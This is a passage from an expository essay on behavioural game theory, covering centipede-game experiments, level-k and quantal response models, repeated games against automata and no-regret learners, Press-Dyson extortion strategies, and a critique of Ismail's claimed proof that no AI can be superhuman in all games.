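McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that about 5% of players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to imitate them for a while, as a rational player imitates tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey later tested this explanation in a centipede game where the total amount of money stays constant, so passing creates nothing for an altruist to give away. According to *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and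 Garcia-Pola, 2016), fewer than half of the pairs stopped immediately even in this game, at least at first. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey found no evidence of players who always pass and gave up the altruist explanation.

### Are chess players different?

Chess players practise looking ahead, so they seem the most likely people to stop at once. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of chess players did so when matched with one another at tournaments, as did every Grandmaster who moved first. In their laboratory games, students stopped at once ten times as often when they faced chess players as when they faced other students. Facing a chess player presumably didn't make the students better at backward induction, so the difference probably came from what they expected their opponents to do.

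Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, followed the tournament design as closely as they could and got nearly the opposite result. At two American tournaments, player 1 stopped immediately in only 3.9% of 102 games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so. Players who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, compared with the guaranteed $4 for stopping.

The same chess players also played a "race to 100", which tests backward induction without depending on trust or generosity. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If they can add 1 to 9, a player who leaves the total at 90 must win, because the opponent can only raise it to between 91 and 99. The same reasoning leads back to 80, 70 and eventually 10, so the second player can always win. If they can add 1 to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78, 67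 and so on down to 1, so the first player can always win.

In 57.3% of the 1-to-9 games, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. In the 1-to-10 version, only 12.6% of first players opened with 1 and then made no mistakes. Even people with long practice at looking ahead had trouble when the pattern was less obvious. Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either version, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Skill at backward induction therefore can't determine whether someone stops.

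Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved differently. Their expectations may have differed, since stopping is sensible for someone who is nearly sure that the other player will stop next. But even in the tournaments where most players stopped, the case for stopping looks weak. causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a set of teaching notes, reproduces the records of those games. International Masters and Federation Masters, the two ranks below Grandmaster, passed at the first move in 11 games. In eight of these, their opponents stopped immediately and the masters got $2. In the other three, the masters stopped at their next turn and got $16. They averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they would have got by stopping at the first move, though 11 games are too few to support a firm conclusion.

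Some behaviour had nothing to do with expectations. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 37% of players who reached the sixth move passed, which cost them $64 and gave their opponents $224 more. They may have been repaying earlier generosity or made a mistake. If they were being generous, the dollar amounts were not their real payoffs, so passing doesn't show that they were irrational.

### Models of limited reasoning

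Level-k models assume that people best respond to overly simple beliefs about the other players. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at any higher level k best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level k − 1. In the guessing game, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, ignoring the player's own small effect on the average. This gives guesses of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 1, 2 and 3.

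The model also predicts that centipede games will run long. In the earlier six-move version, backward induction gives the players payoffs of 2 and 1. If a level-0 player is equally likely to plan to stop at each of their three turns or never to stop, a level-1 player 1 does best to pass every time, and a level-1 player 2 does best to stop at move 6. Player 1 stops at move 5 at levels 2 and 3, at move 3 at levels 4 and 5, and at move 1 only from level 6.

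It seems odd that a level-3 player would think that everybody else is at level 2. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect a mixture of lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average level. A level-k player knows the relative numbers of players at the levels below hers but thinks nobody reasons as far as she does, so she believes that the share of players at a lower level h is f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)]. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games. With that value, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and about 19% at higher levels. In the guessing game, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40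 and guesses 26.7. Repeating this calculation for every level gives a predicted group average of about 33.5, not far from the 36.73 that Nagel observed.

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes almost the opposite assumption. Players have correct beliefs about how often others make each choice, but they don't always choose the best response. In its usual form, the probability of choosing option a is

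P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, given how the others actually play, and the sum runs over all of the player's options. If λ is 0, choices are random. As λ grows, costly mistakes become rarer and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Small errors late in the centipede game can change which earlier moves are best. In the same six-move version, with λ = 1 and this rule applied at each move, player 2 chooses 8 over 7 at the last move only 73% of the time. Passing at move 5 is therefore worth about 5.8 to player 1, close enough to the 6 she gets by stopping that she passes 45% of the time. This makes passing the better option for player 2 at move 4, where he can expect about 6.2 from passing and only 6 from stopping. Repeating the calculation back to the first move shows that player 1 stops there only 18% of the time.

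Iriberri and colleagues compared these explanations by giving the same people 16 centipede games, designed so that the models would predict different choices. In most of the games, only about 10% stopped at the first opportunity. Level-k explained some people's choices and quantal response explained others', and together they accounted for most of the choices that remained. Altruism and dislike of inequality explained very little. Paul Healy's 2017 experiment did find that concern for others mattered, but only in games where passing increased the players' total payoff. In centipede experiments by Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), a version of the cognitive hierarchy combined with quantal response fitted play better than standard theory.

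### The best guess against real people

Suppose someone who knows how people play joins 15 others in the guessing game, and that the others average 36.73, as Nagel's players did in their first round. Her own guess x also counts towards the average, so she wants

x = 2/3 × (15 × 36.73 + x) / 16

which gives x ≈ 24. If she guesses 0 instead, the average is 34.4 and the target is 23. Anyone who guesses between 0 and 46 is then closer than she is. The equilibrium guess loses because it is a best response to a group in which everyone else guesses 0, and this group is nothing like that.

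A player doesn't need to know the average exactly to guess well. In the four groups that Nagel asked to guess two-thirds of the average, the first-round targets ranged from about 22 to 26.5. A guess of 24 would have been within 3 of each target, though another player could still have come closer. A player using the cognitive hierarchy model's predicted average of 33.5 would have guessed about 22, which is nearly as good.

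How low she should guess also depends on how many others share her knowledge. In a large group where half the players guess like Nagel's and the other half best respond to the whole group, the well-informed half should guess about 18. If they make up 90% of the group, they should guess about 6. The best guess reaches 0 only when no naive players remain.

### Defences of the rationality assumption

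Economists have long known that people make mistakes, but they keep the rationality assumption for several reasons, one of which is that people learn. Nagel's results support this up to a point, but even in the fourth round only one player in the two-thirds groups guessed below 1. Learning was faster when the best choice stayed the same. In the groups aiming for four-thirds of the average, 100 was the best guess from the second round on, and 68% of players chose it by the fourth.

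Evidence on learning in the centipede game is mixed. McKelvey and Palfrey found little, whereas *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports play moving towards the equilibrium over ten rounds. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory games, chess players facing one another also converged quickly, but students facing students did not. Learning needs repetition and feedback, so it cannot justify the assumption in a game that people play only once.

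People fit the assumptions somewhat better when the stakes are higher. According to the experimental-economics site EconPort, 7% of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games ended at the first move, compared with 15% in a version with higher payoffs. Even in that version, the first player passed 85% of the time. The chess players in America could have won up to $256, and they hardly ever stopped at the first move.

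Markets might also correct mistakes by rewarding those who notice them. Nagel cites a market experiment with ten buyers and one seller in which play began far from equilibrium and approached it over later rounds. But a market can also reward people for going along with a mistaken crowd. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which entrants had to pick the face closest to their average preference as a group. If investors also make money by predicting what other investors will think, their best strategy may be the equivalent of guessing 24.

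The remaining defence is that perfect rationality is a benchmark and was never meant to describe how people choose. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, found it remarkable that game theory had largely ignored whether it is supposed to describe actual choices. The assumption is clearly useful as a benchmark, since both level-k and quantal response start from a best response and change one part of it. But to decide what to do against people who fall short of the benchmark, a player also needs to know how far short they fall.

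## Does the better reasoner always do better?

A player who knows exactly how an opponent will behave can choose the best response. This knowledge can only help in a zero-sum game, but it can be a handicap in a general-sum game, because an opponent who expects that response can choose her strategy with it in mind.

### A perfect reasoner against a simple machine

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning ability and one who must use a connected finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, for example, is an automaton with two states, one for refusing to confess and one for confessing. It is connected because the other player can bring it from either state to the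 other. The robbers' earlier plan, in which one confession ends cooperation for good, also has two states, but it is not connected because nothing can bring it back from the second to the first.

Gilboa and Samet proved that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. This is surprising because different automata call for different responses. Refusing to confess works well against tit-for-tat, but the best response to an automaton that always refuses is to confess every time. The dominant strategy works by learning which automaton the player faces. He can, for instance, try enough sequences of moves to identify any automaton with up to ten states, then play a best response to it for a long time. Next he tests for automata with up to twenty states, and so on. Eventually the tests will cover the one he faces. Because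 payoffs are averages over an endless game, testing doesn't lower his long-run payoff if the share of rounds it takes up shrinks toward zero.

The machine must be connected because otherwise a test could do permanent damage. Suppose the unbounded player faces either a machine that never confesses or one that confesses forever once he has confessed. He can't tell them apart until he confesses, which would let him exploit the first machine but make the second punish him forever, so no strategy is best against both.

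Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call machines of the second type "vengeful". They extend the theorem to all finite automata by giving the unbounded player a grace period. That player's strategy then has to be the best only among strategies that make the same moves during that period.

The unbounded player doesn't need infinite intelligence, because an ordinary computer program can carry out the dominant strategy, but he may need a great deal of patience. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both confess, and a player who confesses while the other refuses gets 4. One of their automata confesses until its partner makes a particular sequence of moves, like the combination of a lock, and then refuses for as long as the partner confesses. A 29-move combination requires only 30 states. Whatever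 strategy the partner uses, there is some combination it won't find in the first 2^29 rounds (about 537 million), and until it does, it gets at most 1 a round instead of 4. Greater intelligence can't shorten the search, because the machine's behaviour gives no clue to the combination.

Matching pennies has no such locks, because whichever side the automaton shows, its opponent can win 1 by predicting it. Fortnow and Whang found a strategy for this game whose learning time grows only polynomially with the automaton's number of states.

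The difference is even larger if the weaker player can use any reasonably fast computer program instead of a finite automaton. In matching pennies, some program can still learn to beat all of these opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one fast program can keep every other program, however powerful, from getting within a point of the best possible average, even after a grace period. A superhuman AI would presumably be a program too, so this limit would apply to it.

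### How the weaker player can exploit the stronger one

The dominant strategy makes the unbounded player predictable. He will eventually play a best response to whatever machine he faces, so the weaker player can pick a machine to which his best response suits her. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail" in their paper, which is subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak".

Chicken gives a simple example. These are the payoffs used earlier, with the weaker player's first.

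| | Unbounded player: swerve | Unbounded player: drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker player: swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Weaker player: drive on | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two play Chicken repeatedly, and the weaker player chooses a one-state automaton that always drives on. The unbounded player spends the first 1,000 rounds testing it and finds that nothing he does makes it swerve. He can get 2 by swerving and 0 by driving on, so he swerves in every later round. After a million rounds, the automaton has averaged at least 3.996 a round, and he has averaged at most 2.

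His ability to adapt lowers his payoff. If he were also limited to a machine that always drives on, and the weaker player knew this, she would do best to choose one that swerves, and he would get 4 a round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine that always confesses gains nothing, because the other player will confess too. The weaker player needs a slightly more elaborate machine. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier, it could refuse to confess for three rounds, confess in the fourth, and then start again, as long as the other player refuses in all four. If he ever confesses, it confesses for the next 20 rounds before starting again. The unbounded player averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25 if he goes along with this. His best alternative is to confess in the third round of each cycle and accept the punishment, which earns him about 2.17. So he goes along, and the machine averages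 3.25.

Both examples assume that the weaker player cannot replace her machine once play has begun. If she watches the results and can switch machines, the unbounded player may have a reason to hold out.

### Why zero-sum games are different

Gilboa and Samet found the opposite in zero-sum games, where the unbounded player has a strategy that holds the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, even if the automaton is not connected. Blackmail works by making the other player prefer an outcome that is also good for the blackmailer, and no such outcome exists when one player's gain is the other's loss.

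An automaton's security level can also be lower than a person's. In matching pennies, a person's security level is 0 only because she can toss a coin, which these automata cannot do. Once the unbounded player has learned the automaton's pattern, he wins every round, so the automaton gets −1 each time.

Superior memory helps a great deal against a predictable opponent, but surprisingly little against one who can choose her automaton at random. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) considers zero-sum games in which both players choose automata, but one can use a larger machine. As both machines grow, the result approaches what the players would get in equilibrium if they played the game once, even if the larger machine's size is the square, the cube or any other polynomial of the smaller one's. A lasting advantage requires an exponentially larger machine.

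### When foresight is a handicap

A person may be able to exploit a stronger player in Chicken without an automaton, provided the stronger player foresees what she will do and she knows that he does. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his 1983 book on games between ordinary and superior beings. With the payoffs above, the ordinary player has two options.

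| Ordinary player's choice | Foreseeing player's best response | Ordinary player gets | Foreseeing player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Drive on | 2 | 4 |
| Drive on | Swerve | 4 | 2 |

She drives on, knowing that he will foresee it and have to give way. If she thought he couldn't foresee her choice, driving on would be risky, because he might drive on too.

Brams checked how common the paradox is among the simplest games, in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes without ties. There are 78 distinct games like this. In six of them, including Chicken, the ordinary player gets her best outcome and the omniscient player gets a worse one. In two more, she does better than he does but doesn't get her best outcome, and another outcome would be better for both. Foresight that the other player knows about is therefore a handicap in only about a tenth of these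 games.

Far more often, superior powers make no difference. In *Superior Beings*, Brams also considered powers such as being able to keep moving after the other player has to stop, or to make threats. Of the 57 games in which the players disagree about the best outcome, he counted 31 in which the superior being is effectively powerless. He weighted every game equally, though some are surely more common in life, and he warned that his results were conceptual guides with no empirical support.

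Brams thought that a change in the rules could resolve the paradox. In his "theory of moves", the players' first choices only set the starting point, and they can then take turns changing their strategies. Suppose both drivers start by swerving, with 3 each. If the first switches to driving on, she has 4 and the second has 2. The second then drives on too, which leaves both with 0. The first now prefers to swerve, which gives her 2 and him 4. Since she can foresee all this, she doesn't switch in the first place. Both stay at 3, and foresight no longer hurts either of them. These rules are plausible for a dispute that escalates slowly, but less so for Chicken itself, in which the drivers would have to crash before the first could swerve again.

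In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jeff Jordan (2023) disagrees with Brams and argues that nothing resolves the paradox in normal games, where players choose once. He adds that omniscience is not the only divine property that puts a player at a disadvantage in such games. But he says omniscience can help when players each try to do what is best for the others. Such players can all end up worse off, like two people who each keep insisting that the other go through the door first, and an omniscient player would avoid this.

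The paradox also assumes that the foreseeing player will respond to what he foresees. If he can instead bind himself to drive on whatever he foresees, and the ordinary driver learns of this before she chooses, she gets 2 by swerving or 0 by driving on. She therefore swerves, and he gets 4. This works only if he is really bound. If he has merely announced that he will drive on, and then foresees that she will too, he still does better by swerving than by crashing. And if both drivers bind themselves to drive on before learning what the other has done, they crash.

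### Commitment and the leader's payoff

The blackmailer with her automaton, the driver facing an omniscient opponent and the foreseeing player who binds himself all have the same advantage. Each fixes a strategy and leaves the other player to respond. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the other the follower. The leader's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the highest payoff she can get by committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture, when the follower chooses a best response. If the follower has several equally good responses, the definition assumes he picks the one the leader prefers.

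Commitment can be valuable even when the leader has no interest in the move she commits to. In this game Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Ann: down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives Ann 1 more than down whatever Bob does. If they choose at the same time, she goes up, he goes left, and she gets 2. If she can commit to going down, he goes right and she gets 3. She can do even better by committing to go up with probability p and down otherwise. Left then gives Bob p on average and right gives him 1 − p, so he goes right as long as p is no more than 1/2. Ann gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is 3.5 at p = 1/2.

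The leader's payoff is never lower than her payoff in a Nash equilibrium, since she could always commit to her part of that equilibrium. In a zero-sum game it is never higher either. In matching pennies, for example, her best commitment is to toss a coin, which she could do without telling anyone. If she committed to heads, she would lose every time. Commitment also doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the follower will confess anyway.

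Under this definition, the leader does not have to be the better reasoner. She needs to know the follower's payoffs, be able to bind herself to a strategy, and make sure he knows she has done so.

### Playing against someone who learns

In a repeated game, a player can sometimes get the leader's payoff without announcing her strategy, because an opponent who learns from experience will work it out and respond to it. Here a better reasoner does have an advantage, since she can plan around how the opponent learns.

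Many learning programs use a no-regret rule. A player's regret is how much more he would have earned by sticking throughout to the one move that would have earned the most. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other player does. This is a sensible standard for someone who knows little about the opponent.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how well an "optimizer" can do against such a learner. Under mild conditions, they proved that the optimizer can always secure almost the leader's payoff. If that payoff is V, then over T rounds she can get at least

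(V − ε)T − o(T)

where ε is any positive number, however small, and o(T) is a loss that becomes negligible per round as T grows.

Ann and Bob's game illustrates the proof. Suppose Ann goes up 49% of the time, at random. Bob then averages 0.51 when he goes right and 0.49 when he goes left, so each move left adds 0.02 to his regret. If his learning rule keeps his total regret below 1,000 over a million rounds, he can go left at most 50,000 times. Ann averages 3.49 when he goes right and 1.49 when he goes left, so she gets at least 3.39 a round overall, compared with 2 in equilibrium.

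The optimizer cannot beat the leader's payoff by more than a negligible amount if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two moves. But Deng and colleagues found a game with three moves in which she can. The table below shows their example with a small number filled in and lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
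| Optimizer: bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's payoff as leader is 0 here. She would like to play bottom while the learner plays right, but if she commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle.

Now suppose the learner nearly always makes the move that would have earned the most so far, as many popular no-regret rules do. The optimizer plays top for 500 rounds. Left would have earned the learner 5, right 0 and middle −500, so he plays left. She then plays bottom for 500 rounds. After about five of these, left's total falls below right's and he switches to right. Middle is now his best response, since it would earn him 1 every round, but its total starts at −500 and doesn't reach right's until the game is over. The optimizer gets 2 in each of about 495 rounds, or 0.99 a round over the whole game.

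The learner ends with almost no regret, because no single move would have earned him more than about 0 over the 1,000 rounds, yet he has passed up nearly 500 points. A stricter rule, called a no-swap-regret rule, would have protected him. It ensures that, for each move the learner makes, no other move would have done much better in the rounds when he made it. Here, middle would have done far better in the rounds when he played right. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can get at most negligibly more than the leader's payoff against any learner who follows such a rule. A weaker player can therefore limit how much a superior one gains from manipulating his learning, and known methods can turn a no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

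These results mostly concern one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than the leader's payoff. That payoff assumes the followers respond with a Nash equilibrium between themselves, but learners' moves may instead become correlated. The optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark payoff that allows for this correlation.

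### Extortion

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can go further and dictate how the gains from cooperation are divided. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that do this against every opponent. In each round, each player either cooperates (for the robbers, by refusing to confess) or defects. With the payoffs most common in the literature, which Press and Dyson use, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

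Call the players X and Y, and let a player's surplus be whatever she gets above the 1 for mutual defection. X chooses an extortion factor χ, and her strategy guarantees that over a long game her average surplus is χ times Y's. If s_X and s_Y are their average scores, then

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

For a factor of 3, X only has to remember the last round and cooperate with the probabilities in the last column.

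| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities follow from the fourth column. X's probability of cooperating next is the number in that column divided by 26, plus 1 if she has just cooperated. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, that fraction is the expected change in her cooperation from one round to the next. In a long game these changes must average zero, because the share of rounds in which she cooperates can't keep rising or falling. The fourth column must then average zero too, so X's average surplus is exactly three times Y's. Y's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this relation.

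Y can only change the size of both surpluses. If he always defects, X eventually defects too and both get 1. If he always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. He then averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73, whereas each would get 3 if both always cooperated. Since 1.91 is the most he can get, a player who simply adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score will tend to drift towards always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against a strategy with a factor of 5. In every run he reached the maximum of 1.59, while X got 3.94, but they did not prove that this always happens.

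X can't demand everything, because Y has less and less reason to cooperate as χ grows. Her best possible score approaches 4.33, but his approaches 1, which he can get anyway.

A better memory doesn't help Y. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who remembers only the last round, any strategy that uses a longer history gives the same average result as some strategy that also uses only the last round. X doesn't have to be the better reasoner either. A person with some dice could follow the table against a superhuman machine, and if the machine simply maximized its own score, it would get 1.91. Extortion is another form of blackmail by commitment, and either player can use it.

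### Refusing to be extorted

Y has a reason to resist if he understands what X is doing and thinks that she might stop. Press and Dyson compare his position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If Y always defects, he scores 0.91 less per round, but X scores 2.73 less. If she is paying attention and can change her strategy, he can hope that she will lower her factor, perhaps to 1, which gives both players the same score.

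His refusal achieves nothing if X can't or won't respond to it. In Press and Dyson's words, she may have "gone to lunch" and left her strategy to run by itself. Each player would therefore like to be the one whose strategy the other cannot change. If both use extortion, neither gains. Two players who each insist on doing twice as well as the other both get nothing, as the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak observed in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). This is one reason to doubt that extortion would spread through a population, where extortioners would increasingly meet one another. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, extortionate strategies do not come to dominate evolving populations.

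Press was more hopeful about players who both understand the mathematics. A related type of strategy lets each player fix the other's score anywhere from 1 to 3, though neither can fix her own. The players could agree to set each other's score to 3. Neither could then gain by cheating, and each could punish a violation by lowering the other's score for a while.

The same discussion includes Freeman Dyson's comments on a tournament between many strategies. One strategy that extorted twice its opponent's surplus often beat its opponent but had a low total score, while a related, more generous strategy seldom beat anyone and scored highly. A player can therefore outscore each opponent it meets and still have a low total score.

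People sometimes give in to an extortioner that won't change its strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the games were long enough and people knew that the opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than full cooperation would have given them. This is probably because people see no point in punishing a program that won't detect the punishment. They might resist an AI that they believed could detect it and change strategy.

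### What decides who gains

Whether greater ability helps a player depends first on how far the players' interests conflict. The table below compares how the same abilities affect payoffs in Chicken and matching pennies, each played once, with the stronger player's payoff listed first. When neither driver in Chicken can foresee the other's move or commit to their own, we assume they play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each swerves with probability 2/3.

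| What the stronger player can do | Chicken | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither foresee nor commit | 2.67, 2.67 | 0, 0 |
| Foresee the other's move in secret | 3.33, 2.67 | 1, −1 |
| Foresee it, and the other knows | 2, 4 | 1, −1 |
| Commit openly to driving on, or to heads | 4, 2 | −1, 1 |

In matching pennies, it makes no difference whether the weaker player knows about the stronger player's foresight, because she cannot use the information. But she can still break even by tossing her coin unless he can also foresee how it will land. In Chicken, the same foresight raises his payoff by 0.67 if it is secret and lowers it by 0.67 if she knows about it. A superhuman player with a reputation for predicting people would find it hard to keep that secret.

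The weaker player also needs to know the stronger player's payoffs to predict whether committing to drive on will work. Suppose a crash is worth 2.5 to the machine instead of 0, perhaps because it has backups and places little value on the car. The machine then does better by driving on no matter what the person does, so a person who commits to driving on will crash.

Finally, the commitment works only if the stronger player believes it. A person who says she will drive on might be bluffing, unlike an automaton that can only drive on. If the machine believes she will drive on with probability r and swerve otherwise, it expects 4(1 − r) from driving on and 2r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − r from swerving, so it should swerve only if r is at least 1/3. A machine that judges people well would drive on against most drivers who threaten to crash, since few of them would really do it, but it would swerve for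 those few.

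## What changes when one player can read or predict the other's strategy?

In a game of Chicken, a machine facing a driver who threatens to crash must judge whether she means it. If it could read her strategy, it would know and could choose a best response. But a best response doesn't guarantee that a player will finish ahead of her opponent. One purported proof that superhuman machines are impossible depends on the false assumption that it does. Two players who can read each other's strategies can cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

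### A theorem about superhuman machines

In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Mehmet Ismail (2022) offered a proof that no AI can be superhuman in both general-sum games and zero-sum games like chess if people can read its strategy, respond to it rationally and remain unpredictable themselves. He thinks an AI should count as general only if it is superhuman in both kinds of game. He retitled the paper *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* when he revised it in 2023. *Mathematical Social Sciences* published a version with the same central claim in 2024, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024).

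The 2023 revision makes four assumptions about a human and a machine.

- Strategic Unpredictability: whatever strategy the machine predicts for the human, she is free to choose a different one.
- Access to Machine's Strategy: at every point in every game, the human can take the machine's strategy as given, much as a chess player could if she were allowed to consult an engine during a game.
- Rationality: the human chooses a best response to the machine's strategy.
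- Superhuman Machine: the machine is superhuman.

The last assumption needs a definition of "superhuman", which depends on what "outperform" means. The human and the machine take turns in a game where both see every move. Because the game may favour whoever goes first, they play it twice, swapping roles, and may repeat this pair of games any number of times. In the 2022 version, one player outperforms the other if her expected payoff is higher no matter how many times they repeat the pair. The 2023 version changes this definition slightly, with large consequences discussed below.

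A machine is superhuman if it meets three conditions. It outperforms the human in at least one game. The human doesn't outperform it in any game. And in every game, there is some human strategy against which the machine gets at least as much as people get on average when they play one another. Ismail added the third condition to exclude machines that would harm themselves to harm the human. In the 2022 version of that condition, human experts judge whether the machine's strategy is below average.

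The theorem states that the four assumptions contradict one another. Ismail also claims that any three of them are consistent.

### The proof

The proof uses the centipede game with the payoffs introduced earlier. If the first player stops at once, the players get 2 and 1, and if nobody stops in m moves, they get m + 2 and m + 1. The argument in the 2023 version has five steps.

1. Suppose all four assumptions hold, and the human and the machine play a centipede game with an even number of moves, at least six.
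2. If the machine expects best responses from both players at every move, it must follow backward induction and stop at its first turn. It then gets less than people do on average, so it isn't superhuman.
3. Suppose instead that the machine moves first and stops at move 1 with a probability above 0.75. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, it gets less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (m + 2), or 2 + 0.25m. The paper's Lemma 1 puts the human average above 0.8m − 0.5, which is more than the machine can get if m is above 4.55. A superhuman machine must therefore pass at move 1 at least a quarter of the time.
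4. The human reads the machine's strategy and chooses a best response that doesn't involve randomizing. By Strategic Unpredictability, the machine's strategy is not a best response to hers. If each were a best response to the other, the game would end at move 1, which the earlier steps have ruled out.
5. In this game, the player who best-responds gets more than the other unless the first player is too likely to stop at move 1. The human therefore finishes ahead in both roles. She outperforms the machine, so it isn't superhuman after all.

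Step 3 contains a mistake that is easy to repair. Ismail bases Lemma 1 on Krockow, Colman and Pulford's review of centipede experiments. According to Ismail, the lowest average stopping point the review found in games of this type was 0.4 of the way through. In a game of m moves, the lemma treats 0.4m as the number of turns one player has had, but it should be the number of moves both players have made. In a ten-move game, 0.4m is 4. Stopping at move 4 gives the players 3 and 6, an average of 4.5. The lemma instead uses the payoffs from stopping at player 1's fourth turn, which is move 7, and gets an average of 7.5.

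Stopping at move n gives the two players n + 0.5 on average, so the lemma should say 0.4m + 0.5. Step 3 then requires 2 + 0.25m to be less than 0.4m + 0.5, which holds only when m is above 10. A game of 12 moves would satisfy this.

### The best responder can finish behind

Step 5 is harder to repair because a player's best response may be to keep passing and let her opponent stop, even though whoever stops the game finishes ahead (player 1 by 1, player 2 by 3). The following counterexample, which is not in Ismail's paper, uses a 12-move game.

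Suppose the machine passes at its first few turns and then stops with probability 0.6 at each remaining turn. It starts randomizing at move 7 if it moves first and at move 6 if it moves second. The human can read these probabilities but can't foresee the result of any random draw.

With these payoffs, as shown earlier, passing beats stopping whenever the other player's chance of passing next is above 1/3. Here that chance is never below 0.4, so her best response is to pass at every turn unless she moves second and reaches move 12, where stopping gives her 14 and passing gives her 13.

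These are the possible results when the machine moves first.

| How the game ends | Probability | Machine gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stops at move 7 | 0.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Machine stops at move 9 | 0.24 | 10 | 9 |
| Machine stops at move 11 | 0.096 | 12 | 11 |
| Human stops at move 12 | 0.064 | 11 | 14 |
| Expected payoff | | 9.06 | 8.31 |

When the machine moves second, its lead is larger.

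| How the game ends | Probability | Machine gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stops at move 6 | 0.6 | 8 | 5 |
| Machine stops at move 8 | 0.24 | 10 | 7 |
| Machine stops at move 10 | 0.096 | 12 | 9 |
| Machine stops at move 12 | 0.0384 | 14 | 11 |
| Nobody stops | 0.0256 | 13 | 14 |
| Expected payoff | | 9.22 | 6.32 |

The human has read the machine's strategy and chosen a best response to it in both roles, but she is behind the machine in both. The machine also meets the third condition for being superhuman, unless people playing one another average more than about 9.2, which would require them to keep going, on average, past move 8.7.

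She could finish ahead of the machine. Stopping at her first turn would give her 2 against the machine's 1 when she moves first, and 4 against 1 when she moves second. Waiting to stop until just before the machine starts to randomize would give her 6 against 5 or 8 against 5. But each of these choices earns her less than passing does, so Rationality rules them out.

Making the game longer doesn't change the machine's lead if the machine keeps passing until it is the same distance from the end and then randomizes in the same way, because both players' payoffs rise by the same amount.

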